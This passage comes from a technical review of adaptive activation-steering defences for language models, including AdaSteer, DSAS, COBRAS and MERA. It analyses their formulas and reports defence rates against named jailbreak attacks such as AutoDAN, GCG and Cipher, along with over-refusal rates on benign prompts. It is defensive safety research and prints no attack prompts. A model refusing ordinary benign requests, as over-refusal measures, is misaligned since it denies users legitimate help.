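| Multilingual (less common languages) | −68.85 | 0.17 | −14.74 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM (requests hidden in tasks such as editing code) | −65.07 | 0.13 | −25.55 | −0.11 |
| XSTest | −40.65 | 0.08 | 18.36 | 0.32 |
| OKTest | −45.62 | 0.08 | 15.04 | 0.30 |
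| AlpacaEval (ordinary requests) | −50.96 | 0.09 | 5.98 | 0.22 |

AutoDAN prompts get a refusal coefficient of 0.22 and almost no compliance steering. XSTest prompts get a refusal coefficient of 0.08 and a compliance coefficient of 0.32. The method is designed to produce this pattern, but some of the figures are odd.

The AIM entry of −0.21 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.21. A negative coefficient would push these prompts away from refusal, but the steered model refused all the AIM prompts. Llama's lower bound also rules out any value under 0.08. The formula gives 0.235 for the average position, and the upper bound reduces that to 0.22.

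The averages don't lie on one line either. Refusal coefficients stay at 0.08 or 0.09 from GCG's position of −26 to AlpacaEval's −51, then rise steeply. AdaSteer's formula for Llama reaches its lower bound at −64 and its upper bound at −71, so strength varies with position only between those points. Prompts outside that range get one of two fixed values, so the refusal term resembles a switch between weak and strong steering. Jailbroken prompts also average a slightly higher coefficient than ReNeLLM prompts, although they lie closer to refusal. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can happen when some prompts in each group hit a bound.

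The lower bound is small, but it makes the refusal term push the average benign prompt towards refusal, and the compliance term then has to cancel that push. Without bounds, the formula gives zero at a position of −60 and negative values above it, so that prompt would get no such push. The bound is probably there for GCG prompts, which lie even closer to refusal than benign ones. Without it, the refusal term would not steer them towards refusal either. The refusal term gives GCG and XSTest prompts the same strength of 0.08, so only the harmfulness position separates them.

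The compliance figures don't match the published constants. The upper bound on λ_c is 0.25, but λ_c averages 0.32 on XSTest prompts and 0.30 on OKTest prompts. Changing the constant b_c from 0.25 to 0.32 reproduces the averages for six of the seven attacks to within 0.01, so the researchers probably used different settings for this table than the ones in the appendix. Anyone reproducing AdaSteer on Llama from the published constants would get weaker compliance steering than the table shows.

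### One push that depends on two positions

AdaSteer's steering formula has two vectors:

h' = h + λ_r v_RD + λ_c v_HD

The refusal vector v_RD is simply d_RD, with none of the searching and testing of candidates that Arditi and colleagues carried out. For the compliance vector, Zhao and colleagues use

v_HD = d_RD d_RDᵀ d_HD

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The last two factors, d_RDᵀ d_HD, multiply out to a single number, the dot product of the two directions. With k for that number, v_HD = k d_RD. The compliance vector therefore lies on the same line as the refusal vector, and the whole formula reduces to

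h' = h + (λ_r + k λ_c) d_RD

In the two-entry example, k is (3 × −1) + (0 × 2) = −3, so v_HD is (−9, 0). The larger entry of the harmfulness direction, (−1, 2), becomes 0. The formula as printed doesn't divide by |d_RD|², so v_HD is nine times longer than the true projection of d_HD onto d_RD, which is (−1, 0). Dividing would change the scale at each layer but leave the vector on the same line.

At each layer, AdaSteer applies a single push to a prompt, along the refusal direction. The prompt's harmfulness position helps determine the push's size and sign, but AdaSteer never steers along the harmfulness direction. This fits the view that strength should depend on both positions, but not the paper's description of steering along two directions.

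Whether v_HD encourages compliance depends on the sign of k, which is fragile. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the open model GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in absolute value between the harmfulness direction and the change that accompanies refusal. Both papers define their directions differently from AdaSteer, but if AdaSteer's directions are also nearly perpendicular, small errors could flip the sign of k. Both of AdaSteer's directions subtract μ_c, so any error in that average enters both with the same sign. This tends to make k more positive, which turns v_HD towards refusal. On Gemma, where μ_c is an average over five prompts, the bias could be substantial.

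Zhao and colleagues first add v_HD with a positive coefficient, then reverse the sign if the model doesn't become more compliant.

After that choice, the total coefficient on d_RD is λ_r − mλ_c, where m is the size of k. The paper doesn't give m, which can differ between layers, but the Llama averages indicate the range it would need to be in. For AutoDAN the total is 0.22 − 0.03m, and for XSTest it is 0.08 − 0.32m. Taking AIM's coefficient as 0.21, any m between about 0.4 and 2 pushes every jailbreak average towards refusal and every benign average away from it. With a smaller m, ordinary AlpacaEval requests still get a net push towards refusal, and with a larger one, encoded requests start to get a push towards an answer.

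When neither coefficient is at a bound, the total is a weighted sum of activation entries plus a constant, the same form as a linear probe's raw score. AdaSteer differs in that it reads from two layers and uses the sum directly as a signed strength, without converting it into a probability of harm.

### Removing each term

Zhao and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. In another variant, they replaced the compliance vector with the reversed refusal vector. Each cell below lists three percentages in order: the average defence success rate over the seven attacks, the average compliance rate on XSTest and OKTest, and the AlpacaEval win rate.

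| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1 / 94.4 / 50.0 | 41.4 / 95.0 / 50.0 | 30.3 / 86.3 / 50.0 |
| Full AdaSteer | 91.9 / 97.8 / 50.0 | 91.7 / 91.1 / 48.4 | 85.9 / 92.8 / 48.3 |
| No refusal term | 39.6 / 98.6 / 50.7 | 46.0 / 96.6 / 48.8 | 56.6 / 88.7 / 50.0 |
| No compliance term | 91.6 / 74.4 / 45.7 | 92.9 / 79.6 / 36.4 | 92.1 / 90.2 / 33.1 |
| Reversed refusal vector | 92.1 / 95.2 / 47.0 | 87.4 / 90.6 / 48.1 | 91.4 / 96.6 / 46.0 |

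The full method more than doubles defence success on all three models. It also reduces over-refusal on Llama and Gemma to below the unsteered level, which is the practical benefit of allowing a negative net push. Over-refusal gets worse on Qwen.

In these tests, GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a garbled reply to an encoded request counted as a successful attack. That may exaggerate how unsafe the unsteered models are against Cipher, where all three score 0%, and therefore how much steering helps. The attacks also disguise requests from AdvBench, one of the sources of harmful prompts used to find the directions, so the tests are better evidence about new disguises than about new kinds of harm.

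Removing the compliance term on Llama leaves defence success almost unchanged, but compliance on the benign tests drops from 97.8% to 74.4%. The drop is steeper on OKTest, where the model fully answers only 66.4% of the questions. Most of these prompts probably get a refusal coefficient at or near the lower bound of 0.08, about a third of what AutoDAN prompts get. Steering at that strength is enough to make Llama refuse many safe questions, so the compliance term is offsetting refusals caused by the refusal term's lower bound.

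Qwen's results without the refusal term support the algebra in the previous section. If the compliance vector lies along the refusal direction, a negative λ_c should push the model towards refusal by itself, and a positive one should push it away. In the full method, λ_c averaged −0.48 for successful ReNeLLM prompts, −0.52 for Cipher and −0.22 for AutoDAN. With only the compliance term, defence success rose from 3% to 51% on ReNeLLM, from 0% to 23% on Cipher and from 47% to 73% on AutoDAN. For AIM prompts, λ_c averaged +0.31, and defence success fell from 92% to 25%.

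The results with the reversed refusal vector support the same conclusion. If v_HD is a multiple of d_RD, replacing it with −d_RD changes only its scale at each layer. This amounts to setting m to 1 everywhere, which is inside the workable range for Llama. The results are indeed close to the full method's. On Gemma, the reversed vector does better on both defence and over-refusal, although its win rate is lower. The lower win rates support only the conclusion that the scale of the compliance push at each layer matters somewhat, though Zhao and colleagues conclude from them that reversing the refusal vector is inferior.

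Without the compliance term, Gemma's win rate on ordinary requests falls to 33.1%. This drop is surprising because the average refusal coefficient on the ordinary requests that unsteered Gemma answers is only −0.004, which is close to no steering. Either the ablation used different constants or a minority of prompts got much stronger steering than average.

### Other models

The two laws describe Llama better than the other models. On Llama, every group of answered prompts lies on the negative side of the origin along the refusal direction, which fits the paper's interpretation of negative positions as a tendency to comply. On Qwen and Gemma, every group of answered prompts, including the successful jailbreaks, lies on the positive side, so zero doesn't separate refusal from compliance there. The slope of the fitted line can still be useful.

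On Qwen, the refusal and harmfulness positions barely separate harmful prompts from benign ones. OKTest and Jailbroken prompts have almost the same average refusal position, about 122, and the same λ_r of 0.16. Their harmfulness positions are 42.6 and 47.0, which puts the jailbreaks further towards the supposedly benign side. The fitted w_c is also negative, so a prompt that looks more benign on this measure gets less compliance steering. That contradicts the Harmfulness Law, yet the method still works, with an average defence success of 91.7%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the poor separation and credit the result to tuning on the validation set. If so, the use of two projections with tuned constants carries over from Llama to Qwen, but the Harmfulness Law does not.

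On Gemma, the formula for the refusal term reaches zero at a position of 35. The benign groups average between 37 and 54, so their refusal coefficients are negative and the term pushes them towards an answer. Successful jailbreaks get negative compliance coefficients, which push them towards refusal. The split on Llama, where one term adds refusal and the other corrects over-refusal, results from the fit to that model.

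The researchers name two limits. They assume that linear steering is enough, and suggest nonlinear or layer-by-layer versions as future work. Qwen's overlapping positions are one sign that linear steering may be too simple. They also tested only mid-sized models, none above 30 billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AdaSteer raised average defence success from 23.9% to 80.3% at 3 billion parameters and from 59.6% to 93.7% at 14 billion, with win rates of 45.7% and 47.9%. *PatchBench* has since included Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. AdaSteer raised the refusal rate from 18.0% to 73.6% on harmful prompts taken from the model's own failures and on close variants of them, while the share of similar benign prompts that the model didn't refuse fell from 98.6% to 84.2%.

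*PatchBench* also refitted AdaSteer on four smaller models, using 300 answered and 1,200 refused harmful prompts. It applied refusal steering from the middle layers and compliance steering only in the last quarter, so it did not exactly replicate the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, b_r was 106.3, compared with −1.2 in the original, so an operator can't reuse the constants even for the same model. More tellingly, some coefficients had the wrong sign. The Rejection Law needs a negative w_r, but the fit on Mistral-7B gave a positive one, so prompts closer to refusal would get stronger refusal steering. The Harmfulness Law needs a positive w_c, but the fits on both Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B gave negative ones. A small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the refits used 20 times as many answered harmful prompts as the original Llama fit.

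## The view that strength should follow a probe's probability

AdaSteer uses its weighted sums directly as steering strengths. Another approach converts the score into a probability and steers in proportion to it, so a prompt with an estimated 30% chance of being harmful gets 30% of the full steering strength.

A short calculation shows when that is the right amount. Suppose a harmful prompt should get strength α, a harmless one should get none, and the probability of harm is p. If the cost of a wrong strength grows with the square of the error, the expected cost of steering at strength x is

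p(x − α)² + (1 − p)x²

which is smallest at x = pα. If the cost grows in simple proportion to the error, the expected cost for any x between 0 and α is

p(α − x) + (1 − p)x = pα + (1 − 2p)x

This is a straight line in x, so the best choice is at one end, with no steering when p is below 0.5 and full steering when it is above. The proportional rule therefore makes sense if small errors in strength do little damage and large ones do a lot. Otherwise a switch can be better for the same probabilities. Both versions assume that p is accurate and that every harmful prompt needs the same strength.

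An early use of probe-scaled strength was to make models more truthful. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Each probe estimates the probability p that an activation belongs to a truthful answer, and the method multiplies the steering vector by α(1 − p + β). The constant β maintains some steering even when p is 1.

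On LLaMA-7B, steering with one vector at constant strength raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 23.1 to 27.6, and scaling the strength by the probe raised it to 29.7. Using several vectors for different kinds of false answer raised the score much more, to 40.4 at constant strength and 42.3 with scaling, so scaling added about two points in both cases.

### How DSAS sets the strength

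The fullest version of this approach is Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, mostly at Apple, posted in December 2025 and revised in July 2026. The paper is mainly about toxic text and does not test refusal of harmful requests. Its closest experiment is a small one that steers towards refusal sentences when the text is about bananas.

DSAS needs three sets of 32 sentences: a source set that shows the behaviour to avoid, a target set that shows the behaviour to produce, and a control set of neutral text that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the target and control sets both contain ordinary non-toxic sentences, but for refusal they have to differ because the target set would consist of refusals. A probe trained only to tell harmful prompts from refusals could classify an ordinary question as either one.

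The researchers compute the steering from the source and target sets, and the gate from the source and control sets. For the gate, they run the 64 source and control sentences through the unsteered model and, at each layer, average the activations over each sentence's tokens, because they have no labels for single tokens and a toxic sentence may begin harmlessly. They then use principal component analysis to reduce each average to five numbers, and fit a logistic regression on those numbers to estimate the probability that a sentence came from the source set.

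Reducing each activation to five numbers guards against overfitting. With thousands of entries per activation and only 64 examples, a classifier can separate the two sets by chance. But the researchers saw no serious overfitting without the reduction, so its main benefit on their toxicity data was faster training.

When the model runs, this probability sets the blend of the original and steered activations. If steering adds a vector v, the blend is h' = h + α p(h) v, where p(h) is the probability and α is the global strength, which the operator sets once. In the main experiments, h is the output of a layer's attention step before the model adds it to the residual stream. The method adds one dot product per token and layer, which made text generation about 2% to 6% slower than constant steering.

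### The same push at three probabilities

In this example, three activations all have a projection of −1 on the earlier vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their other components differ, so the probe gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. The global strength is 2, and the switch turns steering on when the probability is 0.5 or above.

| Probe's probability | DSAS push | Projection after DSAS | Switch push | Projection after switch |
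|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1 |

If the model's response changes at a projection of 0.5, the switch changes it in the middle and bottom rows, while DSAS changes it only in the bottom row. If the response changes at 0.9, the switch still changes it in both rows, but DSAS changes it in neither, even though the bottom row has a probability of 0.9. The operator can fix the bottom row by raising the global strength to 2.2, but this also raises the push to 1.1 in the middle row and 0.11 in the top row.

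This is one reason why DSAS works best at a higher global strength than constant steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues often use 2 where the constant version uses 1. Their other reason is that toxic and non-toxic tokens lie further apart than toxic and non-toxic sentence averages. On Gemma-2-2B, they measured the distance between tokens at 2.84 times the distance between sentence averages. But they selected tokens that the probe rated above 0.75 or below 0.25, which widens the gap by itself, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the right setting.

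### Strength by token and by layer

DSAS also reads the tokens the model generates, so unlike a gate that reads only the prompt, it can strengthen the steering when a text turns toxic halfway through.

To check whether the strength rises on toxic text, the researchers used 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic comments, a randomly chosen toxic token had a higher gate value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. That is a decent result for probes trained on 64 sentences with no token labels, but the steering also affects many harmless words.

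Each layer has its own probe because layers differ in how clearly they represent the behaviour. The researchers fit the probes on unsteered activations, but in use a later probe reads an activation that earlier steering has already changed. If earlier steering lowers the later probe's score, the push at the later layer is weaker. For example, suppose the later probe would have had a raw score of 2.2, which is a probability of 0.9, but earlier steering lowers the score to 1.0, which is a probability of 0.73. With a global strength of 2, the push at that layer falls from 1.8 to 1.46.

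With refusal steering, this feedback could run the other way. The refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues points from the average harmless activation towards the average harmful one. Adding it moves an activation closer to the harmful examples, so a harmfulness probe at a later layer might well output a higher probability, which would increase the push. A benign prompt that got a small push at an early layer could then get larger ones at later layers. Building the vector from refusal sentences, as in the banana experiment, might avoid this. Reading all the probabilities from an earlier unsteered pass, as AdaSteer does to get its positions, would also avoid it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues don't test this case, and anyone adapting DSAS to refusal should check it first.

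### Toxicity at a matched cost

The researchers applied DSAS to three steering methods. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector, ITI pushes along a direction from a linear classifier, and LinEAS rescales and shifts each entry of the activation by learned amounts. For a fair comparison, they allowed each method the same loss of capability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, could rise by at most 5%, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, could fall by at most 3%. Within those limits, they chose the setting that produced the least toxicity on prompts written to provoke it. The table gives the toxicity scores as percentages.

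| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, constant | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, constant | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS, constant | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS had toxicity scores 18% to 65% lower than the constant method's in all nine comparisons. CAA with DSAS also had lower scores on all three models than the on-off switch CAST and two other conditional methods, MERA and AlphaSteer. The settings appear to have been chosen on the same tests that are reported, which would make every method's results look slightly better than they should. But the Pareto fronts over the full range of strengths also favour DSAS over constant steering, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular setting.

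The gate can't prevent the damage when a steering method severely degrades the text. Applying CAA to the output of each layer's feed-forward step raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's perplexity on Wikipedia from 13.7 to over 100. Perplexity was also over 100 with DSAS, at twice the global strength. Wikipedia sentences should get low probabilities, but even a small fraction of a destructive steering push can do harm when it is applied at every layer. An on-off switch would have left those sentences unchanged if it had stayed off.

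### The banana test

In one experiment, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a stand-in for offensive content. GPT-4 wrote 32 sentences about bananas as the source set and 32 refusals as the target set. The control sentences keep the structure of the banana sentences but change the subject, so "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" becomes a sentence about the domestic cat. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising sentence structure. The probe's cross-validated accuracy varied a lot from layer to layer, and the researchers steered only at layers where it was at least 75%.

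The paper includes continuations of two openings, one about a monkey that loves eating something and one that begins like a fairy tale. With DSAS at a global strength of 2, the fairy tale remained a story about an old man under all three steering methods. Constant steering at strength 1 turned it into remarks about computer code or an ancient Chinese text. The monkey ate cheese or apples instead of bananas under two of the methods, and under the third the text changed to file names.

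None of the printed continuations is a refusal, although the target set contained only refusals, so the test isn't evidence that the gate produces refusals. It is some evidence that a probability gate can leave unrelated prompts unaffected while strong steering removes a topic, but two prompts are too few to estimate how often either effect occurs. The test also has no borderline prompts, such as a question about plantains.

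### Calibration and order

If steering strength follows a probe's probability, the probe should be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the texts to which it gives a probability of about 0.7 are toxic. The researchers tested the probe's calibration on 600 comments, half of them toxic, from the same toxicity dataset that they had kept out of training. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by probability and compared the average prediction in each bin with the true share of toxic comments. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two values, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

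| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.049 |

The probabilities were thus off by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average, and rescaling reduced this error by at most slightly more than a point. That is good calibration for such small training sets, but a well-calibrated probe can still discriminate fairly poorly. At these accuracies, a fifth to a quarter of the predictions fall on the wrong side of 0.5, and a probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this test.

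The test is also easier than real use in three ways. It pools predictions from all layers, so layers whose probabilities are too extreme can offset layers whose probabilities are too mild. It scores sentence averages, whereas the gate runs on single tokens. And it uses equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If only one comment in a hundred were toxic and nothing else changed, a probability of 0.9 from the same probe would mean a true chance of about 8%. An operator who wants strength to match the real probability of harm would have to correct for how rare harmful prompts are, and would then steer most harmful prompts very weakly.

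Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues answer that DSAS doesn't need calibrated probabilities. In their view, the gate only has to rank tokens correctly by how much they resemble the source set, because the global strength sets the overall amount of steering.

Ranking matters more than the exact values, since no rescaling can repair a gate that ranks harmless text above harmful text. But many different mappings from probability to strength produce the same ranking. Squaring the probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.0025, 0.25 and 0.81, which keeps their order, yet no single global strength turns one set into the other. A logistic function steep enough to act as a switch also keeps the order. Ranking alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the probability itself to these alternatives.

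### When the probe carries no information

The researchers also tested the effect of a bad probe by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the training activations for CAA on Qwen2.5-1.5B. As the noise grew, the trade-off between toxicity and capability approached that of constant CAA at about half the strength. A logistic regression that finds no pattern in balanced data gives every input a probability of about 0.5, so DSAS steers every input at about half strength. Doubling the global strength then restores constant steering at full strength.

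They call this a safe fallback, and it is safe in that the trade-off gets no worse than without a gate. But an operator might not notice the failure, and so might not double the strength to compensate. In refusal steering, half strength everywhere would steer many harmful prompts too weakly to cause a refusal and push every benign prompt towards one.

Training noise is also a mild failure, because it keeps the probabilities near the middle. The noise test doesn't cover the case where a probe is confidently wrong about text unlike its training data, as CAST's condition vector evidently was about school arithmetic. A probability near 1 would steer such text at almost full strength. The small losses on MMLU suggest that the toxicity probes didn't fail this way on exam questions.

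DSAS has an optional correction that treats an uninformative probe differently. It multiplies each layer's gate by

max(0, 2A − 1)

where A is the probe's cross-validated accuracy at that layer. An accuracy of 0.8 gives 0.6, and an accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing, gives 0. A useless probe then produces no steering at all instead of half. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the correction gave much the same trade-off between toxicity and MMLU accuracy as before, at higher global strengths. For refusal, zero is probably the better default when the model already has reasonable safety training, because a broken gate would then leave the model as it was.

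### Training the gate and the steering together

The probes in standard DSAS learn to separate two sets of sentences, and nothing in their training depends on what steering does. A second version learns the gate and the steering in one process, with LinEAS as the steering method. It minimises

(distance between steered source activations and target activations) + γ × (change in control activations)

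summed over layers. The first term compares the spread of values in the two sets, and the second is the squared difference between each control activation before and after steering. The gate gets no labels. It learns to stay low on control text because steering that text adds to the loss. Without the second term, the gates rise to nearly 1 for everything and the result is ordinary LinEAS. Joint training also removes the mismatch between layers, since each gate learns from activations that earlier layers have already steered.

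The researchers tried two functions, the logistic function and ReLU, for turning the gate's raw score into a multiplier. ReLU replaces negative scores with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It can therefore switch steering off completely, which a logistic gate can't, but it can also go above 1, so its output is not a probability. The table gives toxicity under the same budget as before.

| LinEAS with | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
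|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Separately trained gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Joint training, ReLU | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| Joint training, logistic | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Joint training helped on Gemma but hurt on the smaller Qwen model. On the larger Qwen model, the ReLU version matched the separately trained gate at this budget but did worse at high strengths, and the logistic version did not meaningfully improve on constant LinEAS across the full range of strengths. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute the mixed results to limited tuning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with the logistic function, toxicity stayed between 12.2% and 13.3% for values of the weight γ from 0.02 to 10, so the choice of γ doesn't seem to explain the results, at least in that setting. At γ = 50, toxicity was 23.1%, close to the unsteered 25.5%, because training then prioritized protecting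 the control text over changing the toxic text.

### A gate with a floor in Dr. No

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli et al., 2026) applies a similar gate to abstention in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Abstention here means declining because the image or question doesn't support an answer, not because the request is harmful. The method finds sparse-autoencoder features that are active when the model abstains and others that are active when it answers, then strengthens the abstention features and suppresses the answering ones.

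The gate reads the average activity u of a few abstention features at the last token of the prompt, and sets

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The threshold τ is halfway between the average u for examples where the model should abstain and the average for examples where it should answer. The temperature T, which controls how gradually the gate opens, is a quarter of the gap between those averages. An average abstention example is therefore 2T above τ and gets a gate value of 0.88, while an average answerable example gets 0.12. A very small T would turn the gate into an on-off switch, like the one Ding and colleagues built from sparse-autoencoder features for refusal.

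An optional floor keeps some steering on everywhere:

g' = g_min + (1 − g_min) g

With a floor of 0.2, the two average examples get strengths of 0.90 and 0.30. The floor keeps some steering in place when the probe misses a case, but it also steers answerable questions more strongly toward refusal.

This gate may miss cases where the model should abstain, because it steers most where the abstention features are already active. Hasanov and colleagues chose those features using only unanswerable questions on which the unsteered model correctly abstained. A question that the model wrongly answers with full confidence may barely activate them, so the gate would stay low where steering is most needed. AdaSteer's refusal term instead steers hardest where the model is furthest from refusing.

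On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, the gated method raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% in the model LLaVA-1.6. Correct answers to answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5% despite the gate. The researchers made the gate optional when they tuned the method on validation data, and tuning selected it in every final configuration. They give no scores for uniform steering, so it is unknown how much the gate helped by comparison.

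### The alignment coefficient in COBRAS

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use a logistic gate without training a classifier. Their method, COBRAS, keeps the length of an activation fixed and rotates it towards the desired behaviour. One of the factors that set the size of the rotation is the alignment coefficient

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos θ))

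where θ is the angle between the activation and the difference-of-means direction from undesired to desired examples. (Another factor weakens steering on prompts unlike the training data.) An activation that points away from the desired side gets an s near 1, and one that already points towards it gets an s near 0.

The formula compares two scores from an earlier method called SphericalSteer, one for the desired direction and one for its opposite. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), SphericalSteer rotates an activation only when the opposite direction is sufficiently favoured. COBRAS turns the comparison into a graded strength.

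The coefficient has the form of a probe's probability, with the weights set by the difference of means and the constant b set to zero. It isn't fitted to observed frequencies, so it isn't a calibrated probability. It equals 0.5 exactly when cos θ is zero, and, as with the zero threshold in ALTSTEER, there is no general reason for the two groups to divide there.

κ sets the steepness. At κ = 0, every activation is steered at half strength. At the default of 20, s falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the cosine rises from −0.05 to 0.05. At 80, it falls from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0 over the same range. Raising κ therefore moves the formula from constant steering towards an on-off switch. Dalili and colleagues varied κ on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored how often the answers were both truthful and informative.

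| κ | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 36.9 | 64.8 |
| 0 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| 20 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| 40 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| 80 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 67.4 |

On Llama and Mistral, varying the strength at the default setting scored about six points higher than steering everything at half strength. The steepest gate did about as well as the default on Llama and slightly worse on Mistral. On Qwen, uniform half strength was best, and every increase in κ lowered the score. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are confounded, because changing κ also changes the average amount of steering.

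They ran a better-controlled test on Llama, with the factor for unfamiliar prompts turned on. Fixing s at 1, instead of letting it vary with the activation, raised the share of truthful answers from 74.8% to 81.5% but lowered the share of informative answers from 88.2% to 52.1%. They then reduced the overall strength until the average rotation matched that of the full method. This brought truthfulness down to 75.5%, close to the full method's 74.8%, but only 74.1% of answers were informative. For the same average rotation, varying the strength with the activation therefore kept more answers informative.

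## The view that steering should be zero when unneeded and just sufficient otherwise

A logistic gate pushes every prompt at least slightly, while a switch applies the full push to every prompt that triggers it. An intermediate rule would leave an activation unchanged if it already meets some limit, and otherwise push it just far enough to meet that limit. A cost model in the next section leads to a rule of the same form. MERA calculates this smallest push directly. ASTRA and AlphaSteer also aim to avoid steering benign prompts, but they choose the size of the push on harmful prompts differently.

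### The smallest push that meets a limit

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), a method for finding the smallest change to an activation that lowers a probe's prediction to a chosen limit.

Take a linear probe with the raw score s = w·h + b, and suppose its probability must not exceed q. The logistic function always rises, so a limit on the probability is also a limit on the raw score:

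t = ln(q / (1 − q))

This is the logit of q. If s is already at or below t, the shortest change is no change. Otherwise the score has to fall by s − t. Adding a vector u to the activation changes the score by w·u, and any part of u at right angles to w adds length without affecting the score. The shortest u therefore lies along w. Writing it as cw changes the score by c|w|², and setting s + c|w|² equal to t gives

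u = (t − s) w / |w|² if s > t, and u = 0 otherwise

For example, let w = (1, −1, 0), b = −1 and the limit be a probability of 0.5, so that t = 0. The activation (1, −2, 3) has a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. Since |w|² is 2, the push is −1 times w, or (−1, 1, 0). The steered activation is (0, −1, 3), and its score is exactly 0. The activation (1, 2, 3) has a score of −2, a probability of 0.12, so it gets no push. An activation just over the limit would get a push close to zero, so the push doesn't jump at the limit as it does with an on-off switch.

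(The paper's separate formula for the coefficient has a sign error. As printed, it would steer only the activations that are already below the limit. The formula for the whole vector is correct.)

The expression has the same form as the required dose in the geometry behind AdaSteer's Rejection Law. AdaSteer fits a line to recorded doses, whereas MERA calculates the dose from the probe.

The rule pushes an activation away from whatever the probe detects, so using it for refusal would require some care. With a harmfulness probe, it would make the model represent a harmful request as more benign, which could well make the model more willing to answer. The probe would have to detect the outcome to avoid, such as the model answering a harmful request. Or a harmfulness probe could select the prompts to steer, and the rule could then raise their refusal scores to a set minimum. Hedström and colleagues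 mention refusal only as future work.

### Fewer errors on classification tasks

MERA is designed to reduce wrong answers on tasks with a fixed set of labels. Its main probe estimates the model's error, defined as one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The probe is a linear regression with no constant b or logistic function, so the limit applies directly to w·h. The version with a logistic function is an extension. MERA steers at every layer and token, which worked better than steering only at the best layer. The push at each layer is the shortest for that layer, but the total may not be the shortest possible.

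Hedström and colleagues chose the limit by measuring what steering did to the model's answers. They tried ten limits on 250 labelled examples (210 for exam questions) and accepted a limit only if it raised accuracy by more than

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of limits, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With δ = 0.01 and 250 examples, accuracy has to rise by about 12 percentage points. If no limit passes, MERA leaves the model unsteered for the whole task.

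The tests covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, five tasks and two ways of reading the model's answer, for a total of 60 comparisons. In the main results, MERA improved accuracy in 24, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in 2. Constant steering along the weights of a logistic probe reduced accuracy to zero in six of these comparisons. On the two sets of exam questions, MERA made no difference in 19 of 24 comparisons.

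The largest gains are less impressive than they look. On spam detection, MERA raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B from 10.8% to about 89%. But about 86% of the messages in that dataset have the same label, so always giving that label would score nearly as well. The unsteered model probably gave the rarer label almost every time, and steering may have done little more than reverse its default answer. The 12-point test also can't have applied everywhere as described, because the results include a small gain for instruction-tuned Gemma on a sentiment task where it scored 90% without steering and so could not have gained 12 points.

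Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later tested MERA on toxic text. It reduced toxicity to 13.2%, 4.6% and 15.3% on their three models, which was better than constant ITI each time but worse than ITI with DSAS. They point out that MERA has no separate control set like the one in DSAS, which would matter more for refusal than for toxicity.

### ASTRA and the centre of the activations

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) describes ASTRA, a defence for vision-language models. An attacker can alter the pixels of a harmless picture so that the model answers a harmful request sent with it. ASTRA subtracts a direction associated with such attacks instead of adding a refusal vector.

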